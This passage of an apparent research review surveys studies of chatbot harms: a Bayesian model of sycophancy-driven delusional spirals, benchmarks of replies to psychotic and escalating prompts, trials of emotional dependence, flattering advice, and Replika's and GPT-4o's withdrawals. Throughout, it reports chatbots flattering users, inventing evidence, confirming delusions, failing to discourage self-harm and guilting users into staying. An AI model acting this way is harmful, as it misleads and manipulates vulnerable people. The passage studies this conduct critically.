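Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that only a gullible or unwell person could fall into such a loop. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, they used a mathematical model of an ideal Bayesian, a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

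The user is unsure whether vaccines are dangerous or safe. In the model they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. A user who is 70% convinced that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, like two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 40% chance of pointing toward danger, since vaccines are safe. If they were dangerous, the chance would be 60%.
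3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion it has just heard, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

p_new(H) = p(reply | H) × p_old(H) / Z

Here H is one of the two hypotheses, p(reply | H) is how likely the user thinks this reply would be if H were true, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The user's opinion of the chatbot enters the formula through p(reply | H).

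Suppose the user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, says that they seem dangerous, and receives a reply that supports this. A naive user thinks the chatbot always picks evidence at random and reports it truthfully. For this user, the reply has a probability of 0.6 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.4 if they are safe, so the user's belief that they are dangerous rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 60%.

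An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. Chandra and colleagues have this user begin by treating every value of π, the share of replies that are sycophantic, as equally likely. For the first reply, this amounts to assuming that half of all replies are sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot would agree whatever the truth was, so the probability of the reply is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if they are safe. Belief in danger rises only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or 53%.

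Chandra and colleagues also considered a "factual" chatbot that may choose which true evidence to report but may not invent any. The same calculation gives these beliefs in danger after one reply:

| User | Chatbot | After a reply that agrees | After a reply that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Either kind | 60% | 40% |
| Informed | May invent evidence | 53% | 40% |
| Informed | Only selects true evidence | 58% | 37% |

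Agreement from the factual chatbot shifts the informed user's belief more, because that chatbot can agree only when it has real evidence to report. But real evidence for a false belief is easy to find. When the chatbot has two pieces of evidence to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one suggests vaccines are dangerous, even though they are safe.

A single reply changes a naive user's belief only slightly. To become 99% certain of danger, the user must receive twelve more replies supporting it than opposing it. The feedback makes such a surplus more likely. If the chatbot can invent evidence and π is 0.8, 48% of replies support danger while the user is undecided, and 80% do once the user is 90% convinced. With an impartial chatbot, the share stays at 40% whatever the user believes.

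Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, π, and counted how often the user became at least 99% certain of the falsehood. A naive user almost never did with an impartial chatbot. This happened significantly more often when π was only 0.1, and in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. They cite measurements of 50% to 70% sycophancy in leading models.

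Restricting the chatbot to true statements made these spirals less common but did not prevent them. Informing the user also helped. The informed user still spiraled more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but less often once π reached 0.6, because the user can tell when a chatbot agrees with everything. At lower values of π, the chatbot sometimes disagrees, so it seems honest and the user gives its agreement more weight. With both remedies, the risk was smaller but rose with π.

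The simulations also separate the effect of the loop from the effect of bad information in general. Chandra and colleagues ran a version in which the chatbot invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. At every level of π above zero, naive users spiraled less often with this chatbot than with the sycophantic one. In the model, some of the harm therefore comes from the link between the user's opinion and the next reply. Someone who checked each of the factual chatbot's replies for accuracy would find no errors.

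It is less clear how far this applies to people. Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist. But a person can ignore a chatbot or trust a doctor more, while the user in the model has no other source of evidence. The modeled user also starts undecided, and the rates fall if the user leans toward the truth at the start. The outcome is not a delusion in the clinical sense, because a delusion persists despite contrary evidence and this user would abandon the belief given enough of it. The model explains how a rational person could become very confident of something false, which might be one stage in developing a delusion.

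### Single prompts

The loop can start only if real models go along with delusional statements. Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) tested this with single prompts rather than conversations in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. They wrote 79 prompts expressing psychotic symptoms, based on a standard clinical interview, and 79 ordinary prompts of similar length and language. In August 2025 they entered each prompt into three versions of ChatGPT: the free version, GPT-4o, and GPT-5 Auto, which was then the default for paying users. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

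The odds of a worse rating were about 26 times as high for psychotic prompts as for ordinary ones in the free version, and about nine times as high in GPT-5 Auto. When the researchers analyzed each version separately, the odds ratios were 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5 Auto. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the free version's ratio runs from 18 to 113, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Auto.

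Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities, as PsyPost did in its headline *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of replies to ordinary prompts were inappropriate. An odds ratio of 26 would then mean that 58% of replies to psychotic prompts were inappropriate, about 12 times the rate for ordinary prompts.

A single message was enough to produce these failures, so deployment only reveals them. The study covers only ChatGPT, which OpenAI has since updated, and it combines several abilities in a single rating. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), the team plans to assess separately whether a reply recognizes psychosis, avoids reinforcing it, conveys urgency and offers resources.

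### Scripted conversations

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduces psychosis-bench, a test made up of 16 scripted conversations in which a user moves over 12 messages from ordinary loneliness or curiosity to acting on a delusion. Eight models responded to these scripts, and GPT-4o-mini scored their replies. A reply scored 0 for delusion confirmation if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it neither challenged nor supported it, and 2 if it agreed or elaborated. The average was 0.91. Models suggested seeking help in only 37% of the turns where that was appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never suggested it.

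Average scores for delusion confirmation ranged from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5 at 0.42 and GPT-4o at 1.08. Each scenario had two versions, one that stated the delusion and the harmful intent openly and one that disguised both as reasonable requests. Models did significantly worse on the disguised versions. Au Yeung and colleagues give the example of a user who has just lost a job and asks which New York bridges are taller than 25 meters. The question is harmless by itself, so the model has to connect it to the job loss to recognize the danger.

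Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a much larger study, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They collected 18 reported cases in which chatbots had seemingly contributed to serious harm, three each for psychosis, suicide, depression, anorexia, addiction and homicide. They used GPT-5 to turn these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, then wrote messages for each user that followed clinical descriptions of how the condition develops. GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Sao10K Euryale answered the messages, producing 8,640 conversations averaging about 18 exchanges each.

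A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It classified 37% of replies as worsening the situation, 53% as improving it and 10% as neutral. The 37% figure reflects a language model's assessment of how appropriate the replies were, not the share of users who would get worse. To keep the judgments independent, the researchers showed the judge each reply without the earlier conversation. The scoring could therefore miss harm that builds up across replies that are each acceptable on their own.

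In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same script of 30 messages, one a day, in which a stressed and sleepless user gradually becomes psychotic and increasingly suspicious of technology. Four psychology students rated how far each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem. The table shows when some of the models first treated it as one, and when they first advised the user to limit or stop talking to the chatbot.

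| Model | First clinical interpretation | First advice to step away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Day 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never |

Intervening earlier is not always better. Sterna and colleagues criticize Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the user as a patient too soon and withdrawing. GPT-5.1 Instant had the opposite problem, since it kept offering itself as the user's helper after identifying the crisis.

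Claude Sonnet 4 scored best of the eight models on psychosis-bench, yet here it never described the user's state in clinical terms. The scripts probably explain much of the difference. Users in psychosis-bench propose dangerous actions within 12 messages, while Sterna and colleagues' user deteriorates slowly. A model can evidently respond well to an obvious crisis and still miss a gradual one, so a good score on one script is weak evidence that the model will be safe on another. Each model also went through the 30 days only once, so chance may have affected the exact dates.

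### What a long history does to the next reply

None of these three tests isolates the effect of a conversation's length, because the user's messages become more disturbed as the conversation gets longer. Researchers can separate the two by asking the same question after conversation histories of different lengths.

Nicholls and colleagues tested five models using a conversation between ChatGPT and a researcher playing "Lee", a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot has taken the name Anima and claims to be conscious, and Lee thinks he can edit reality. The team gave each model the same 16 test prompts after none of the conversation, its first 50 turns, or all 116 turns, and human raters scored the replies.

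As the conversation history grew, the riskier models (GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro) tended to get worse, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant tended to intervene more firmly. These two often took responsibility for the earlier replies, which had been presented to them as their own, so that the change of course would not feel like a betrayal. A short test would therefore have underestimated the danger of some models and the safety of others.

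In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on chat histories from 18 real users who had reported psychological harm. They replayed passages of up to 20 messages, had the model reply at each user message, and used GPT-5.1 to check each reply for 16 kinds of behavior, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love for the user. They then repeated the test with more of the original conversation before each passage. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

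A longer history usually contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. When Moore and colleagues adjusted for this, 100 more messages still raised delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and romantic or similar behavior by about 6. The effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero, which fits the view that agreement is only part of the problem.

GPT-5.4 became more delusional with longer histories in this test, while GPT-5.2 Instant had become safer with longer histories from Lee's conversation. The two tests used different models, scoring and histories. Lee's conversation focuses on a delusion that escalates steadily, and the chatbot's claim to be conscious is an obvious warning sign. Real conversations are more varied, so the warning signs may be harder to spot.

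### How much newer models have improved

*DelusionEval*, from August 2026, also compares generations of models. The table shows how often the judge found each kind of behavior in the original transcripts, in a rerun of GPT-4o and in GPT-5.4.

| Behavior | Original transcripts | GPT-4o rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or similar | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
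| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The difference between the last two columns is the fairest measure of progress. The researchers chose the passages because they contained harmful replies, so almost any rerun would look better than the original, even with the same model. The original products had hidden instructions and a memory of earlier conversations, which the rerun left out. These may also explain some of the gap between the original and the rerun. If they do, tests of the model alone understate how harmful the product's replies are.

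GPT-5.4 is a large improvement over GPT-4o, but progress has been uneven. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, behaved delusionally in only 32.3% of replies, while a version of Grok 4.20 without extended reasoning did so in about 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 produced romantic or similar behavior in 27.0% of replies, twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no statistically clear difference.

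Such results can also go out of date without notice. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested nominally the same OpenAI model twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026).

### A flaw in the model or a product of the conversation?

A failure that becomes more common after 350 messages suggests that the interaction contributes to it, because the conversation has changed how the model responds. But Moore and colleagues reproduced the failure by replaying transcripts with no user present, so the model's part in the loop is a flaw that deployment reveals rather than creates, though short tests underestimate it.

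Any failure that deployment creates would lie in how the user responds to the chatbot, which the scripted tests leave out. In psychosis-bench, the user's messages follow a script and become more delusional even if the model challenges every claim. Such a test measures whether a model joins in with a delusion, but can't show whether joining in makes the delusion worse. Dohnány and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues do let the chatbot's replies change what the user says next, but the first group simulates the user with a language model and the second with an equation. A simulated user that becomes more paranoid is a program producing more paranoid text, which can't show that a person would have become ill, or that the same person would have stayed well without the chatbot.

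The mathematical model predicts that a chatbot that agrees selectively will make people more certain of false beliefs, even when everything it says is true, and that warning them about sycophancy will reduce the effect without removing it. Researchers could test these predictions on people. For example, they could randomly assign volunteers to more or less agreeable versions of a chatbot, have them discuss an ordinary mistaken belief for several weeks, and measure their confidence in it during that time. This would test the user's half of the feedback loop without trying to induce psychosis.

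## Emotional dependence in experiments and after product changes

Several teams have randomly assigned volunteers to different chatbots for a few weeks to test whether chatbots cause emotional dependence. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to the chatbot. The same inference isn't safe for groups the researchers didn't assign, such as people who chose to chat a lot and people who chose to chat a little, because they may have differed from the start.

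### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss anything they liked, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), or a daily impersonal prompt. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), they registered their research questions in advance and paid participants $100.

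Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it. The dependence scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The average was 1.45 when participants first answered it, which suggests that most felt little dependence. They had already used the chatbot for a week by then, so the trial could not detect any change during that week.

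People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, with a range from 1 minute to nearly 28. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people whose social lives were getting worse may have chatted more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't rule out the second explanation, because someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and chat more as a result.

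The researchers did assign the format and the topic, and the effects of both were small. Users of either voice were less lonely and less dependent than users of text. People given personal prompts were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. A more humanlike voice or a more intimate subject therefore does not always deepen attachment. The text conversations were also more emotional than the voice conversations. An automated classifier labeled 47% of the chatbot's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one.

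Even these comparisons are not fully randomized, because the analysis adjusts for time spent chatting, which the format affected. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. A voice user who chats for six minutes a day is therefore typical, but a text user who does the same is unusually keen and may be more prone to attachment as a result. Comparing the two could make text look worse than it is.

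The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socializing fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, to push its replies toward or away from humor, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and interest in the user. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was warm and personal at a setting of +1 and cold and formal at −1. This kind of control is harder for users to override than written instructions.

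In a representative sample of 2,028 British adults, each person talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned the topic (emotional matters or UK politics) and whether the model could use earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

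| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Over the month, enjoyment and attachment moved in different directions. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

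Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, since people can go on wanting what they no longer much enjoy. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. One in 23 is only about 4 percentage points, so most people with the pattern would probably have shown it with the relationship-avoiding version too.

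These are early signs of attachment, well short of clinical dependence. Using a relationship-seeking version for four weeks had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and questioned them a month later. The relationship-seeking version did not increase their desire for AI companionship or their belief that AI is conscious, though it increased both in the first trial, where people used it regularly for a month. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two trials, but the contrast suggests that these effects need repeated conversations, as a failure created by deployment would.

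Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 would score about +0.28 on the same scale. Access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although participants noticed it. Jain and colleagues found that memory can make a model more sycophantic, but this doesn't show that it makes people more attached.

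### Relief from loneliness

Chatbots can also make people less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-focused assistant. The companion helped mainly because people felt heard. The relief also appeared in a week-long study. In a separate six-week study, students with a wellness-oriented companion had better emotional and general well-being than students without the app.

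In another experiment, however, daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion chatbot. The comparison may have favored the peer, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions.

Short-term relief can coexist with dependence, because a lonely person has good reason to return to something that helps for an hour. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month.

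### Taking the chatbot away

Trials that give people a chatbot cannot easily show how it has already affected established users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked for messages participants sent to ChatGPT from other devices.

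Going two weeks without AI, rather than one day, reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. Participants also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their emotional state, general well-being and working hours did not change. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered the follow-up.

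Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of these people. Only about 3% of the conversations Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so most participants were not looking for company. Some said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A chatbot may therefore reduce human contact just by answering questions that people used to ask one another, even if no one is emotionally attached to it.

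The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, while those who gave it up for one day could earn $5.71. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, but only 74% of the one-day group did. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this difference. They recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users.

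Their results also bear on the link between heavy use and loneliness in the ChatGPT trial. The benefit of stopping did not depend on daily use, but if time with a chatbot makes people lonely, the heaviest users should have gained most. People who had held their accounts longer did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines.

The long-term evidence on companion apps is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, but only 439 answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with people. But users chose how much to use the app, so a worsening social life could have led them to use it more and also made them unhappy.

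### Advice that flatters

Dependence is worse if the chatbot also damages the user's other relationships. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophantic advice makes people less willing to repair a conflict. They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom most Reddit commenters had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

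The table shows how people who received sycophantic advice differed from those who received the alternative.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machinelike tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

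The researchers measured willingness to repair by asking about steps such as apologizing or changing one's behavior, and by examining letters that participants wrote to the other person. Half of the people in the sycophantic condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters in the other condition. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI changed the effect.

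Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusting their source more. In the live conversations, they were also 13% more likely to want to use the chatbot again for similar questions. This is what "dependence" means in the paper's title, and it is much weaker than emotional dependence.

The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the comparison chatbot was not neutral. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They explain that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, in which case flattery had a smaller effect than the figures suggest.

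*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, built by using a second model to remove approving language from its replies. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic version were afterwards less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The sycophantic chatbot's users were also almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

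They did not spend less time with other people, so the chatbot seems to have changed their feelings about their relationships before their behavior. People in the neutral group felt better understood by humans than by the chatbot by an average of 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The effect on satisfaction was small, and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They had also chosen dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery should matter most.

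### Why a company might keep a harmful feature

Companies learn what users want largely from ratings, repeat visits and time spent, and the features in these experiments do well on all three. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots for three turns each, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Training the next model on choices like these would make it more flattering, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update.

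Short tests also exaggerate how much people will like such features. A company that compared Kirk and colleagues' versions after one session would see an 11-point advantage for relationship-seeking. After a month, the advantage would be only 4 points, and users would be sadder when conversations ended and more eager for AI companionship. If the company measured only whether people came back, it would count that attachment as success.

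Companion apps offer a more blatant example. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The chatbots answered more than a third of them with an emotional appeal to stay, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, because of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

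Anyone can find a chatbot's manipulative farewells by typing "goodbye", so deployment only reveals this flaw. Sending a few extra messages in response is not dependence, though the farewells would make stopping harder for a user who is already struggling to stop. The researchers also found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company's interests may partly coincide with its users' over a long enough period. A team that judges a change by this week's activity will not notice that.

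### Replika's change in 2023

No ethics committee would let researchers make people fall in love with a chatbot and then alter it, but a company did something close to this in February 2023. This created a natural experiment, in which researchers compare what happens before and after an outside event changes people's circumstances.

Replika is an app that offers an AI friend, partner or spouse, and about half of its users had a romantic relationship with theirs. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Companions that had returned a user's advances now replied, "let's change the subject". One user quoted in *AI Gossip* (2025) wrote, "It's hurting like hell." Others described their companions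 as "lobotomized", according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), and some reported suicidal thoughts. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) measured the reaction using 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Language models sorted the posts by emotion and by whether they were positive or negative. After the change, positive posts rose from about 24 to about 60 a day, and negative posts from about 23 to about 141. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. That share barely changed over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell after another Replika update in June 2023, so the season or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the reaction.

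The data are better evidence that the change upset people than of how many it harmed. Upset users are more likely to post, and a post demanding a refund also counts as negative. Sadness was the most common emotion after the change, but its lead over anger, fear or surprise was not statistically significant. The share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. If those percentages apply to the same set of posts, that is an increase from about 4 posts to about 63. The fivefold rise in share is large, but it is weak evidence of how the change affected the app's millions of users.

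On March 24, the company let users who had joined before February restore their old companions. A drop in distress after that would be good evidence that the change had caused the distress, but the posts that De Freitas and colleagues analyzed end in February.

### The withdrawals of GPT-4o

A similar reaction followed when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some of them describing the loss of a friend or partner, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

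Unlike Replika, ChatGPT is a general assistant, so these users had become attached to a product that OpenAI had not sold as a companion. But the evidence is mainly public complaints, which are harder to interpret than the Replika posts. Some people missed GPT-4o's warmth, while others thought it wrote better or disliked having to change how they worked. Researchers would need to survey the same users before and after a withdrawal to separate grief from annoyance. Users had more notice of one of OpenAI's two withdrawals than of the other, so similar surveys around each could have shown whether a warning reduces distress.

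These episodes suggest a problem with testing a feature by removing it. If a feature makes people dependent, removing it may distress them at first, even if they are better off later. A company that removed a romantic companion and counted complaints for a month could wrongly conclude that the feature had been good for people. Zhao and colleagues' participants became less lonely without AI, but they had volunteered, mostly used it for practical tasks and knew they would get it back.

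### Have people always grieved for lost products?

Users' grief over a changed chatbot looks like a clear case of a failure that deployment creates. It depends on their shared history with the chatbot and on a company's decision to change the product, so no test of the model alone could find it.

One could object that attachment to chatbots is nothing new, since people get attached to all sorts of things. Children mourned their Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, and viewers grieve when a television character dies. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, customers were so angry that the company brought back the original within three months.

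De Freitas and colleagues tested part of this argument by asking 120 Replika users how they would feel if various things, including Replika, ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale of expected mourning, Replika scored 64, above the user's favorite brand (47), app, car, voice assistant and game character, but below a pet (75). Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favorite app or car as by losing Replika, so the difference was specific to mourning. However, users were only predicting their feelings, and the researchers recruited them through Replika's official forums, where devoted users gather.

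These results suggest a difference of degree, which makes grief for a chatbot an inherited kind of failure, though the chatbot may still have caused each case. The better objection is that these users were already vulnerable, which could explain why they became attached to Replika but not why distress surged just after February 3. Typical Replika users include people with few friends and people going through hard times, who might have become attached to something else and lost that instead. But their vulnerability did not suddenly change on February 3, so the company's decision caused the surge.

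Chatbots also differ from most lost objects in ways that could make the grief worse. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes an analysis of 582 Reddit posts in which some users felt that Replika had needs and that they had to look after it. A discontinued drink disappears from the shelf, but Replika's companions kept their names and went on talking while rejecting people they had previously welcomed.

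The grief in the Replika posts is strong evidence that an abrupt change to a companion chatbot can hurt people who are attached to it. It is much weaker evidence that the attachment was bad for them before the change, since people also grieve for good friends. Emotional dependence, as defined here, includes losing other relationships or activities to the chatbot, and the posts don't show how often that had happened.

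## Over-reliance and skill loss in experiments

People can rely on a chatbot too much without feeling any attachment to it. Psychologists and engineers studied such over-reliance in factories, ships and aircraft decades before chatbots existed, so it is largely an inherited failure. Researchers have since tested whether chatbots cause it too, and whether conversation makes it worse.

### What earlier automation showed

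In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described what is left for a person to do when a machine runs a process. The operator has to watch for faults and, when one occurs, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to diagnose the fault. But an operator who mostly watches gets little practice, so these skills decline even though they are needed when something unusual goes wrong. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) describes the central irony as automation depending more on a highly skilled operator as it becomes more sophisticated.

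In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor a system poorly or make biased decisions. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, the crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also described automation "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. They argued that abuse can promote misuse, so an operator's over-reliance may be partly the designer's fault.

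Over-reliance on a chatbot can have three outcomes:

- Accepting a wrong answer: the user follows a mistake that they would otherwise have avoided.
- Failing to learn: the user completes a task with help but doesn't acquire the skill it was meant to teach.
- Losing a skill: someone who could do a task gets worse at it through lack of practice.

### Accepting a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

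Some participants had a chatbot running GPT-4o beside each puzzle that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, of 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

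When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same tempting answer by themselves. A comparison with people who had no chatbot is a better guide. Participants with the faulty chatbot were about 14 percentage points less accurate, and they consulted it on 53% of those puzzles. If it affected only the people who consulted it, it caused about 27 extra wrong answers per 100 consultations.

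Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) similarly found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The payments and feedback helped, but participants who received them still accepted most of the wrong answers.

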